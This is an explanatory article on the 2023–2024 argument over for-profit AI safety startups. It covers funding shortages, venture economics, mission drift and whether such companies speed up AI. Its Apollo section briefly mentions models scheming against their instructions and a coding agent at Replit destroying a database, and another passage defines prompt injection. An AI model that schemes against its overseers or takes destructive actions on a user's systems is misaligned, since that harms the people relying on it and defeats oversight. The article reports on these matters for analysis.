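# The debate over for-profit AI safety startups, 2023 to 2024

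## Why AI safety researchers began to argue about startups

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns alignment, which means designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave well. The people in this debate worried most about catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of very capable systems. Researchers test what AI models can do and how they behave (evaluations, or evals) and study what happens inside them (interpretability). They need salaries, computing time and office space.

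Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum argued over whether people with these worries should found for-profit safety startups. These are young companies, usually funded by investors, that aim to reduce risks from AI by selling a product or service. LessWrong is a forum on reasoning that became a main venue for discussing AI risk. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Most safety groups outside the large AI companies depended on grants, and the argument started while grants were hard to get.

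### Who paid for AI safety in 2023

Much of the philanthropic money came from two wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong survey last updated in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million and got part of its income from Open Philanthropy. The survey also values the safety teams inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at roughly $32 million a year. That figure is based on guessed team sizes and salaries, and independent researchers could not apply for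 any of that money.

AI safety projects had lost another large funder, the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched this charitable fund in February 2022, and by August the fund had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Some recipients had to return money, or hold it back in case the bankruptcy court asked for it. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams, froze $255,000 for this reason.

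By the middle of 2023, grantmakers were describing a shortage of money. In July, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that funders had complained for years of too few good projects, but that within a month or two funding had become the constraint. Wentworth relied mostly on word of mouth. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, published in August, gave firmer numbers. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600 each. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5. The passing score had historically varied between 2.0 and 2.5, but they had raised it to 2.9. According to the fund's grant report for April 2023, they also temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar.

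At the end of that August, Linch and calebp (2023) reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the LTFF wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months but expected to receive $2.1 million. Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing it a fixed sum and would instead give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit. Linch and calebp attributed the low donations mainly to the FTX crash, and partly to a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Many participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had applied for money to continue their projects and were waiting for an answer. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, rated those applications above the usual standard.

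By 13 September donors had given about $1.1 million, which the matching offer turned into $3.3 million, and Linch no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months. But it still had to turn down promising applications for lack of money. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (calebp, 2023), published in November, described such applications using invented examples that blended real ones.

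Established programmes had funding trouble too. AI Safety Camp had stopped paying its three staff in June 2023, and its two organisers ran the next edition as volunteers. On 24 January 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) that they would not run another edition without funding. The camp survived and scheduled a tenth edition for January to April 2025.

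A refused application is weak evidence of a funding shortage by itself, since funders also refuse projects they think are poor. People also disagreed about whether money was the tightest limit. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an argument from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that talented people were scarcer than funds. It adds that SERI MATS had 460 applicants for about 60 places in the summer of 2023 and cost less than $1 million to run, which points to a lack of people able to lead and mentor. Venture capital does not directly supply mentors, but it can pay for jobs. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* identified a shortage of research jobs as the bottleneck. It said that able people therefore worked alone or left the field, and that working alone was not an option for someone with a mortgage and a family. Catalyze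 also had trouble raising money for its own programme, for which it sought $635,000 and had about $130,000 by the middle of 2024.

A later essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual puts the OpenAI Foundation's equity at $180 billion and cites a pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. If that money arrives, a shortage of grants will be a much weaker reason to found a company than it was in 2023, and advocates will have to rely on their other reasons.

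### Legal forms and investors' money

A non-profit may charge for its services, but it has no owners and cannot pay out a surplus as profit, so investors cannot buy a stake in it. An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and can sell their shares at a gain. A public benefit corporation falls between the two. It is a US for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. But in Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, only shareholders, not customers or the general public, can sue to enforce that duty.

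In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho recommended that safety startups incorporate as public benefit corporations. He thought stronger safeguards might be preferable in principle but would put investors off, because OpenAI's non-profit board had dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and lost the fight that followed. In a later EA Forum post, *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol argued more broadly that founders should not treat a non-profit as the default way to do good, and described a for-profit as "just an alternative legal vehicle for doing good".

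Most of the startups under discussion would have relied on venture capital, in which specialist funds invest cash in young companies in exchange for new shares, known as equity. This reduces the founders' percentage of ownership, which is called dilution, and the fund often takes a seat on the board. The fund usually earns little or nothing until an "exit", when a larger firm buys the company or the company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Venture funds commonly run for about ten years, so they need exits within that time. Esben Kran, another advocate, warned founders in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* (2024) to take investment late and to write agreements that let them keep control, because investors want a profit.

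Venture funds expect most of their companies to disappoint. Suppose a fund puts $4 million into each of 25 companies. Twenty fail and return nothing, four return their $4 million, and one returns fifty times the investment, or $200 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $216 million. A founder of one of these companies has put their career into a single company and has no share in the others. The most likely result for the founder is several years' work with nothing to show for it. An investor can therefore accept odds that a founder might sensibly refuse.

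The same arithmetic affects what investors want from a company. In the example, a firm that earns steady, modest profits adds almost nothing to the fund's returns, even if its founders are content and its product makes AI safer. The fund therefore needs each company to try for the fiftyfold result.

Some advocates wanted to treat the whole field of safety startups as a portfolio, like a venture fund's. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (vaniver, 2024), a May 2024 essay for the consultancy AE Studio, argued that most such companies would fail and that the few successes would matter enormously. A commenter on the essay replied that a low chance of success is not itself an advantage, because for a prize of a given size, the expected value (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it) rises with the chance of success. The comparison with a venture fund is also imperfect because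 a fund cannot lose more than its stake, whereas a safety company that ends up making dangerous systems more powerful leaves the world worse off than if nobody had founded it. The essay concedes part of this in a footnote, which says that failures in AI may spread and that experiments are riskier than in ordinary engineering.

### The people and the posts

Kran was among the most persistent advocates. He founded Apart Research, a non-profit that runs fellowships for newcomers to the field and research hackathons, where teams build or test something over a weekend. A biography from Apart Research lists seven funders that had given Kran grants for AI safety, among them Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, so he knew the grant system first-hand. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million,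 and left it in 2023 because he was concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. He later became chief executive of Goodfire, an interpretability company. AE Studio, which sells consulting to businesses and also does alignment research, hoped to launch safety startups of its own.

The sequence of events began in late 2023, when Catalyze Impact put out a call for founders for an incubator it was planning. Incubators help people found organisations by matching them with co-founders, providing mentors and introducing them to funders. Catalyze asked for people who would start research organisations and did not specify a legal form. Its fundraising proposal mentioned venture capital only as a source of money that Catalyze might help founders tap "responsibly" if they could not find enough elsewhere.

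Ho published his list of company ideas in mid-December 2023. A few days later, on 18 December, *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023) set out AE Studio's research agenda. The advocates knew each other's work. Ho commented on a draft of that agenda, and AE Studio thanked him again for help with its 2024 essay.

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher of AI safety and ethics, wrote on 26 January 2024 that reading the announcement from AI Safety Camp made him "very sad". In *Workshop (hackathon, residence program, etc.) about for-profit AI Safety projects*, he asked whether someone could organise an event to speed up for-profit safety projects. He reasoned that venture capital is a different pool from safety philanthropy, so a company that raises it need not take a grant that could go to someone else. As a partner, he suggested Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people find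 co-founders and start firms. Its co-founder Matt Clifford had represented the British prime minister in preparing the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Leventov said that he had no experience of running such programmes and was only suggesting the idea.

His only answer came the same day from Kabir Kumar, who said that AI-Plans, a website for collecting and criticising alignment plans, was already doing this through events called the Critique-a-Thon and the Law-a-Thon. Another reader asked how that addressed the question, and added that the site did not explain who had created it, how it worked or what problem it would solve. Kumar replied that new writers would be updating the site's description and that a rebuild was under way, but neither he nor the other reader described a way to found a company.

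Something closer to Leventov's idea already existed elsewhere. In his 4 February EA Forum post on commercial openings in AI safety, Kran mentioned that Apart had worked with Entrepreneur First on hackathons for AI security founders. AE Studio's essay appeared on the EA Forum on 31 May 2024. Around the end of August, Apart held a hackathon on safety startups, which drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries. Kran and Archana Vaidheeswaran described the hackathon in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, published on 13 September, and called themselves "cautiously optimistic".

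Doubts had appeared in the comments from the start, and the two sides came to differ over three questions.

Businesses pay for chatbots that do not embarrass them and for software that keeps intruders out. They have little reason to spend much on preventing a catastrophe unless regulators or insurers require it, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer and seller.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, raised the worry under Ho's list that if customers do pay, they might gradually pull the company away from its founding purpose towards whatever brings in money. This is usually called mission drift.

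The debate also covered whether a successful safety company would speed up progress in capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Under Catalyze's call for founders, a commenter asked what plan Catalyze had to avoid repeating the history of the leading AI labs, which the commenter said had all grown out of attempts to found safety organisations. Another reader disputed that history.

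## The case for safety companies

Kran opened *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* by comparing the more than $67 billion a year going into AI development with the about $250 million going into AI safety, a ratio of about 268 to 1. He took the gap as a sign that safety researchers were overlooking commercial customers.

A commenter objected that the $67 billion must already include a lot of work on reliability, security, monitoring, data protection and even interpretability, since most of the AI work at the commenter's own job was of this kind. Kran agreed completely. He replied that his main point was that the safety field made too little use of commercial markets, whereas commercial AI already gave reliability and security a healthy priority. The exchange suggests that businesses do pay for such work, but also that the ratio overstates how neglected it was. The gap between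 investment and safety funding also doesn't show how much customers would pay for safety.

### Four markets and three conditions

Kran divided the opportunity into four markets. The first was safe deployment, which covers products that keep an AI system reliable and hard to misuse once it is in use. His examples included Lakera, which protects chatbots from data leaks and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. He also expected new laws to create work for auditors, as Europe's data protection rules had done. The second market was interpretability and oversight. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs to know how the system reached its answer. Fiddler sells software for explaining and monitoring models.

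Kran's alignment market included better training data and more reliable ways of making models follow their users' intentions. His examples were Google DeepMind and AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit for finding discrimination in models. The last market was defence against AI-enabled attacks, and his examples were the cybersecurity companies Darktrace and CrowdStrike. Kran's examples show that customers pay for security and monitoring. They offer much less support for a startup that sells alignment, since his two alignment examples were a free toolkit and a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models.

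By September 2024, Kran was more selective. He and Vaidheeswaran set three conditions for a company to do good in their account of Apart's hackathon. The company's profits must depend entirely on improving AI safety, it must have a deep technical background, and it must not try to compete with the frontier labs. The profit condition is very demanding. A company that protects chatbots earns more as more businesses adopt chatbots, whether or not humanity becomes less likely to lose control of AI.

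Kran had also listed risks in his February post, including loss of control to investors. He warned that a company's research will probably shift towards less useful work if its income does not depend on safety, and that a culture of rapid growth can divert it from its purpose. He advised founders to first solve the problem of incentives and show that customers want the product, for example by reaching $1 million in annual recurring revenue. This advice is sensible but hard to follow once a venture fund is pressing for a very large return.

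### What Ho thought customers would buy

Ho thought companies could attract different people and grow without depending on donors, though he did not think they were inherently better than non-profits or regulation. Many would have to start with their customers' immediate problems, but he expected this to put them in a good position to work on larger dangers later.

One of Ho's ideas was to sell red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong or be misused. Software companies already pay for penetration tests, where hired hackers try to break into their systems. Ho expected companies that build or use language models to buy the equivalent by subscription. The startup would employ skilled human testers and train its own model to generate attacks. He saw real demand from the frontier labs, but there were so few of them that the market would consist of a few large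 contracts.

For evals and auditing, Ho proposed a mixture of software and services. The software would track whether a company was following the required practices, while staff would audit its compliance and test its models for dangerous capabilities. He thought separate companies might end up doing the auditing and the capability testing, and that auditing would be the better business because capability testing would need a lot of manual work for some time. An evals company would also have to compete with non-profits that offered the service for free.

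Monitoring software would record every response from a model in use, display failures on a dashboard and alert staff to serious ones. Several startups that had each raised $50 million to $100 million were already adapting older products to do this, and established firms such as Datadog already had customers to sell it to. Ho conceded that most of the behaviour companies monitored would be mundane, but hoped monitoring might also give early warning of a dangerous capability.

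Ho guessed, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, that risk and compliance would eventually account for a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending. On $100 billion of spending, 5 to 9 percent would be $5 billion to $9 billion, enough to support several large companies. But risk and compliance also covers privacy, bias and ordinary legal work, some of which customers do themselves. The forecast therefore supports the claim that founders could build big businesses, but gives little indication of how much of the money would go towards preventing a catastrophe.

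### Feedback, teams and patient investors

vaniver's essay for AE Studio gave reasons that would still apply if grants were plentiful. Alignment is such a large problem that researchers can find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. AE Studio suggested that they work on a smaller problem and use their customers' opinions as a feedback signal. A footnote admits the drawback, which is that the company then learns how society perceives the problem and only indirectly how things really are. A customer can tell whether a chatbot leaked data last week, but not whether a training method will still work on a much more powerful system.

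The argument is stronger for companies that sell tools or services to alignment researchers, because those customers can judge what helps their work. AE Studio thought such companies should fund themselves from revenue where possible. It still wanted organisations working directly on alignment to be well funded, and accepted that philanthropists or governments might need to pay for public goods.

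AE Studio also argued that a team that has finished one project together can respond faster to the next problem, and that employees who make money can fund other safety work. Safety companies would also employ people with ordinary technical skills who are not suited to independent research. These benefits depend on whether the people involved still care about safety once they are rich or in demand elsewhere. AE Studio considered any resulting boost to AI capabilities negligible compared with existing investment in them.

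Finally, the essay said that OpenAI had never given its safety team the resources it had promised, and that investors might pay for neglected experiments that existing organisations were reluctant to fund, in return for large rewards if the experiments worked. The most ambitious of these were greatly increasing human intelligence and reproducing a human brain's workings on a computer, known as whole brain emulation. Ordinary venture funds need their money back too soon for such projects, so AE Studio wanted to build a community of investors willing to wait longer. It also suggested "windfall trusts", through which founders would own small stakes in one another's companies and so get some of the diversification that a venture fund has.

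AE Studio acknowledged that investors might instead push founders towards the same fashionable ideas. There was some sign of this in September 2024, when Kran and Vaidheeswaran counted more than 20 startups working on model evaluations, a field where non-profits were already active.

One commenter, who worked at an AI startup, thought investors would most likely profit by selling the startup to a large AI company. If AI more capable than humans was only three to five years away, the commenter argued, the largest AI companies would soon be desperate for alignment staff and intellectual property. The commenter added that the prospect of a sale would discourage a startup from publishing all its findings, which would hurt other researchers.

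### BlueDot's version of the argument

BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups*, published in March 2026, restates much of this case and adds to it. BlueDot runs AI safety courses and an incubator week for founders, and Lysander Mawby, who worked on the essay, was building a safety company himself. The essay concedes that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but argues that companies may still be the best way to get safety measures widely used.

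Like AE Studio, BlueDot treats revenue as a check on whether work is useful. It argues that grant-funded groups can keep going for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers, whereas a company without customers quickly learns that its work isn't useful. Its newer argument, about distribution, is that an executive who does not believe in catastrophic risk may ignore a research paper but still approve buying a monitoring tool. It adds that governments can require companies to use a product once it is on sale.

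BlueDot compares AI with card payments, which pass through the shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank. Fraud checks can help at each stage. A request to an AI application also passes through several layers, so safety companies can add protection outside the frontier labs. The argument works well for misuse of a deployed product but is less convincing for a dangerous model still inside the lab that trained it.

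The essay estimates that venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. The company Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, which BlueDot compares with what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. But most of that venture money was never available to safety companies. BlueDot describes the idea that safety products will sell well as a hypothesis for founders to test.

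BlueDot's historical examples include Volvo, which gave away its patent for the three-point seatbelt, and WhatsApp, which brought encrypted messaging to billions of people. As the essay points out, all its examples needed the resources and market position of a large company. They show what a safety company might do after it has succeeded, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

### How big the market is

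*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, July 2024) cited a forecast that the world market for AI assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year on average. AI assurance is the testing, auditing, monitoring and securing of AI systems for the firms that build or use them. The forecast came from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm that had an interest in a high figure because, according to DNV, it invests only in AI assurance. DNV has itself committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund.

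The category is also broad. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who took their definition from Juniper, included alignment techniques and interpretability tools, but also content moderation, watermarks for AI-generated media and tamper-proof enclosures for computer chips. They said these technologies did not yet exist at scale and demand for some was weak, so they wanted the British government to spend £50 million on prizes and other payments for solving particular technical problems.

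The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK. The report, which drew on an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, put their combined gross value added at £1.01 billion (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had adopted assurance in-house. The specialists accounted for £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each on average, but their number had grown quickly, from 17 in the government's 2023 study of the AI sector.

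DSIT projected that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at a similar rate to the previous five years, roughly 18% a year. Juniper had forecast growth of more than 100% a year. From Juniper's figure, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had calculated that British firms might earn about £18 billion a year by 2030 if they won the same share of the world market as they had in cybersecurity. Their figure is for revenue and DSIT's is for value added, which is smaller, so the two are not directly comparable, but they also rest on very different expectations of growth.

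The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible figure for 2035 to £18.8 billion if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. It still started from the £1.01 billion estimated for 2024, so the increase reflects a more optimistic growth assumption rather than a new measurement of sales. The roadmap also said that the quality of available assurance was unclear.

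The market-research company Gartner (2026) puts worldwide spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. If spending kept growing by 60% a year after that, it would reach about $20 billion in 2030, less than a tenth of Juniper's forecast. Gartner counts a narrower set of products, mainly software for protecting AI applications, controlling how staff use AI and managing compliance, so its figures do not refute Juniper's. But they show that the part of the market with established products is growing fast and is still fairly small.

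DSIT found that most buyers wanted to protect their reputations. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red-teaming, one of the services Ho had suggested selling. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a later LessWrong post, points out that a large cybersecurity industry emerged as breaches became expensive. Demand for AI assurance may grow in the same way, though mostly for protection against the kinds of failure that have already cost companies money. The market figures therefore support Kran's argument much more strongly for deployment, monitoring and security than for alignment.

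Gartner sees many startups entering the markets for protecting AI applications and controlling their use. It expects larger cybersecurity companies to buy these startups, so investors could plausibly get their money back through a sale. In compliance software, it expects the big vendors to keep their lead.

### Practical barriers for founders

A writer on the EA Forum with experience of the AI safety field was much less optimistic about a founder's prospects. There were few safety organisations to sell to, and most of the major ones were non-profits with tight budgets and slow purchasing. Products for them required specialised knowledge and could be expensive to develop. A startup whose first idea fails normally looks for another problem its customers have, but in such a small field there might be no other problem worth building a business on.

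Suitable founders were scarce too. People who worried about AI often wanted to do research themselves, or thought too little time was left to build a company. Experienced entrepreneurs saw a small market with few funders and a poor reward for the risk. The writer also thought that funders in effective altruism asked for detailed plans for impact too early, when founders need to try things quickly and change course. Small exploratory grants were one suggested remedy.

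Most of these barriers apply to companies that sell to safety organisations. Kran and Ho mainly had in mind selling to ordinary businesses, which are far more numerous and have more to spend. One commenter on the EA Forum post also recommended selling to ordinary businesses instead. Another suggested insuring AI products, since an insurer would have a commercial reason to study the risks closely and could offer lower premiums to companies that took precautions.

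Selling to different customers does not produce more founders or staff, though. The UK government reported in 2025 that assurance providers were struggling to find people with the full range of skills they needed, including machine learning, law and technical standards. Auditors also had trouble getting access, because companies may refuse to share training data or model details for fear of exposing commercial secrets.

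## The objections and the replies to them

### Mission drift

In his 2023 comment on Ho's list of company ideas, Hobbhahn described how a company can drift from its purpose without anyone choosing to abandon it. His first example was a company that sells a product only to pay for its safety research. At some point it has to decide where to put its best people, and it puts them on the product because the company may not survive without it. Investors, status and growth add pressure in the same direction, and Hobbhahn thought these pressures were much more tangible than any towards safety.

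His second example was a firm that sets out to evaluate the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few labs build such models, while many businesses use weaker ones and would pay for tests of their own applications. If, hypothetically, three labs each paid $1 million a year and 200 businesses each paid $50,000, the firm would earn $3 million from the labs and $10 million from the businesses, even though the work for the businesses matters less.

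Hobbhahn also worried that founders could easily rationalise each of these decisions. They can always say that revenue will help them grow and hire, and sometimes they are right. But some investors will have joined only for the product, and some employees will only want to ship it, so turning back gets harder over time. He concluded that profitable safety work was possible but hard, and advised founders to take money only from people who fully understood the mission and believed in it.

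One commenter replied that all these points amounted to saying that people could do better alignment work if they did not have to worry about profits. The commenter agreed, but said this only helped people who had another source of money, and asked whether the alternative was to keep a day job and do alignment at night. This was a good reply while grants were scarce, but it does not apply to a company that drifts so far that it does harm. Another commenter thought that a company's governance and culture mattered as well as its business model. Hobbhahn had already largely granted this in his advice about staff and investors.

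Kat Woods, who gives careers advice on AI safety, published *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* on 15 August 2025. She answered yes, but advised trying a non-profit first. A non-profit has to please its funders, but they usually want to improve the world too, so it mostly adapts its aims to their judgement of what would help. Customers usually want a product that improves their own lives straight away, and Woods thought that having to please them distorted a company's aims far more. She also thought that moving fast in the wrong direction was pointless. She made an exception for expensive research that only a handful of funders could afford. If those funders have said no, a company may be the only option left.

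A founder writing for Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, made nearly the opposite complaint. He treated impact as magnitude multiplied by direction and thought that some people worried so much about direction that they neglected magnitude. But by the same formula, a company whose direction is negative does more harm as it grows. He acknowledged that growth can change the direction, since a company that expands quickly struggles to hire only people who share its mission and has to give votes to investors who put profit first.

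BlueDot accepts that many startups with a strong safety case will drift into capabilities work or more lucrative markets. It replies that researchers at non-profits also have bad incentives, such as the need to publish at prestigious conferences, and that drift is often "a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was poor. The second point is reasonable for a product that nobody needs, but a lack of customers is poor evidence against work on catastrophic risk, because buyers have little reason to pay for it.

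### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research started in 2023 as a project of the non-profit Rethink Priorities, which gave it charitable status. On 20 January 2026 it announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. It expected demand for its research and evals to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. A separate product team would sell software for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents, while philanthropists would keep funding some of the research. The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit at a value set by an outside firm.

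Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, published a personal essay with the announcement, *The case for AGI safety products*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant AI that can do safety research by itself, such as projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He argued that some products could be profitable and also make such systems meaningfully safer if two conditions held.

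The first condition is that the company's incentives line up with safety, so that improving the product for customers also reduces the risks from the most advanced systems. Hobbhahn thought this had become more realistic since late 2024, when researchers began to see early versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that scheme against their instructions. Ordinary customers had begun to see such failures too, and he mentioned the loss of a database at Replit, a coding platform.

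The second condition is that what a company learns by making today's AI products safer must transfer to much more powerful systems. Hobbhahn expected AGI to be a scaled-up version of current models, so tools for testing and monitoring them would still be useful. The problems that businesses and frontier labs face must also overlap. A business wants to stop its AI from leaking private information, while a frontier lab also needs to know whether a model it uses internally is scheming. A good method for monitoring one kind of failure could be adapted to the other, and access controls that keep out human intruders could also restrain a misaligned AI.

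Hobbhahn called the assumption about transfer "very load-bearing". He said that people who think safety depends mainly on theoretical breakthroughs should not find his argument convincing. He wanted theoretical work to stay in non-profits, along with most work on AI governance, because without a clear business case the market would force an organisation to switch to something else. He suggested a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation for useful research that might make money on a small scale but not attract investors.

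Hobbhahn also returned to his worry of 2023, which he now called getting "pulled sideways". Labs that buy a company's safety evaluations may pay more for capability evaluations, or for environments for training their models. A safety monitor can also be used to analyse capabilities. If the labs are too small a market, the company may turn to business customers whose problems have little to do with AGI. Hobbhahn said he was personally concerned about motivated reasoning, because a founder can argue, sometimes correctly, that almost any of these moves is good for safety in the long run.

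One commenter thought safety founders were too eager to find the perfect product at the start, and should instead build whatever sells, then return to safety work a year later with more capital and a large team. This is close to Hobbhahn's first example from 2023, and the commenter did not explain why the company would return to safety. Hobbhahn suggested a funded six-month trial. If the team found a suitable product, it would become a PBC and the funder's money would become a stake in the company. Otherwise, it would become a non-profit and the money would become a donation.

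Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market, so it is exposed to the pull that Hobbhahn had described. He thought monitoring was the most obvious candidate for a good safety product, but said nobody had yet verified this in practice. Apollo has kept working with frontier labs. In November 2026 it reported on a pilot in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. That is a good sign, but ten months is a short time to look for drift.

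### Whether safety companies speed up AI

A company can keep to its mission and still do harm if its work brings dangerous systems closer. vaniver's essay for AE Studio lists several ways this could happen. A safety startup might discover better algorithms, increase demand for AI or turn into a capabilities company. It might also engage in safety-washing, which means presenting work that does little for safety as safety work.

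AE Studio replied that capabilities researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by orders of magnitude, so anything a safety startup added to capabilities would be "functionally negligible". It added that such startups might attract money and staff that would otherwise go to companies with no interest in alignment. It expected safety-washing to grow in non-profits and government as well as in business, and thought that people who cared about safety should compete with those who only pretended to.

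It also cited its own survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the statement that alignment research with some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done. That rule is very strict, since almost any useful research has some chance of advancing capabilities, and a researcher could reject it and still oppose a particular company. The respondents were also judging restrictions on their own kind of work.

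In a comment on 31 May 2024, vaniver, speaking only for himself, estimated that voluntary restraint was slowing capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving safety progress. If dangerous AI were ten years away without restraint, safety researchers working at full speed would complete ten years' worth of work before it arrived. Slowing capabilities by 5% would delay its arrival to about 10.5 years (10 ÷ 0.95), but researchers working at half speed would complete only about 5.3 years' worth by then. With a 5% slowdown in capabilities, restraint would increase the amount of safety work done in time only if it slowed that work by less than about 5%.

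The calculation assumes that only the amount of safety work finished before AI reaches a certain level matters. Restraint would be worth more if governments could use the extra six months to pass laws, or if some research takes time no matter how many people work on it. The halving is also a guess, which vaniver justified by assuming that the people most interested in safety tend to work in the areas most likely to be transformative, so their holding back has an outsized effect. The figures are also for the whole field, while a founder needs to know the ratio for one company, which could be much better or much worse.

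The subject came up again in 2025, after news that people connected with the research group Epoch had started a company called Mechanize. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a member of Coordinal Research, which was working on automating safety research, complained that people in the field completely disagreed about the same startup. Coordinal had spent the previous two months moving towards non-profit status, but was still wondering whether a for-profit company could bring more money into safety.

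One commenter replied that, as far as they could tell, every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had been net negative, so such people were founding too many companies. The commenter later called this too general, limited it to "every generalist frontier AI company", and said that narrow companies with almost no chance of accelerating AGI were probably net positive. The revised objection is still serious for frontier labs, but it mostly doesn't apply to a firm that sells monitoring or red-teaming.

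Habryka thought that almost all startups were good for the world, and that the harmful ones usually bet on building very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. But he thought people worried about AI risk were in particular danger of being drawn to those harmful businesses if they set out to make money, because they expect these technologies to matter sooner than most investors do, which gives them an edge there. He also thought a company could fairly easily do slightly more good than harm, but that making a substantial contribution to safety was a very different question.

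Critics in 2026 focused on demand. A commenter on BlueDot's essay argued that the difficulty of getting AI to behave is an important brake on its development, and that labs would respond to a new alignment technique by racing harder at the same level of risk. BlueDot's side replied that labs race for money and invoke national security regardless of the state of alignment research, but conceded that if AI stopped making obvious mistakes, campaigners might find it slightly harder to win public support for a pause.

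A reader of *The case for AGI safety products* who was thinking of building safety monitors had a similar doubt. The reader argued that if unreliable AI is less profitable, a monitor that makes it reliable also makes developing the underlying models more profitable. The reader suggested that founders ask whether the capabilities team of a company that cared about safety only for the sake of profit might build the same thing. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would plausibly make AI applications more capable and effective, but he thought they were very unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people were already working full-time. He also thought little harm would come from programmers outside the labs getting faster. His reply addresses the concern about technical progress much better than the concern about extra money flowing to the labs.

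Some advocates present the same effect as a benefit. *How profits can drive AI safety*, an article in Transformer, compares safety companies to the cybersecurity industry, which made the internet economy possible by making it trustworthy, and warns that AI's acceleration will stall unless somebody deals with its risks. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay spoke of a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe, and it is negative if the safer system is worth more. This view is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's argument, because if safety products are what allow businesses to use AI widely, their effect on demand is not negligible. AE Studio's reply works better for small research companies than for the very successful product companies that venture funds hope to back.

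### OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents

Critics also point to what happened to earlier organisations, and the standard example is OpenAI. *Why AI safety should be for profit* recounts it, although the paper supports the for-profit side. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with an explicit commitment to safety and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year.

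Anthropic is the more disputed case. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, saying they would put safety first. One critic on the EA Forum argued that the damage had started earlier, because Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 and pressed for rapid scaling. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead and then use its lead to make the models safe before releasing them. The critic answered that other companies did not invest on that scale until after ChatGPT, so there had been no race to win. If that is right, a small group of safety-minded people sped up the whole industry. vaniver noted that his own numbers seemed to have been different in the past.

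The essay's defence of Anthropic relies on the company's recent conduct. Anthropic refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards, with a $200 million contract at stake. It also gave its Mythos model first to a small group of trusted partners, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers exploited them. These decisions are evidence that a company under commercial pressure can refuse a powerful customer, but they do not settle whether having another frontier lab makes the world safer.

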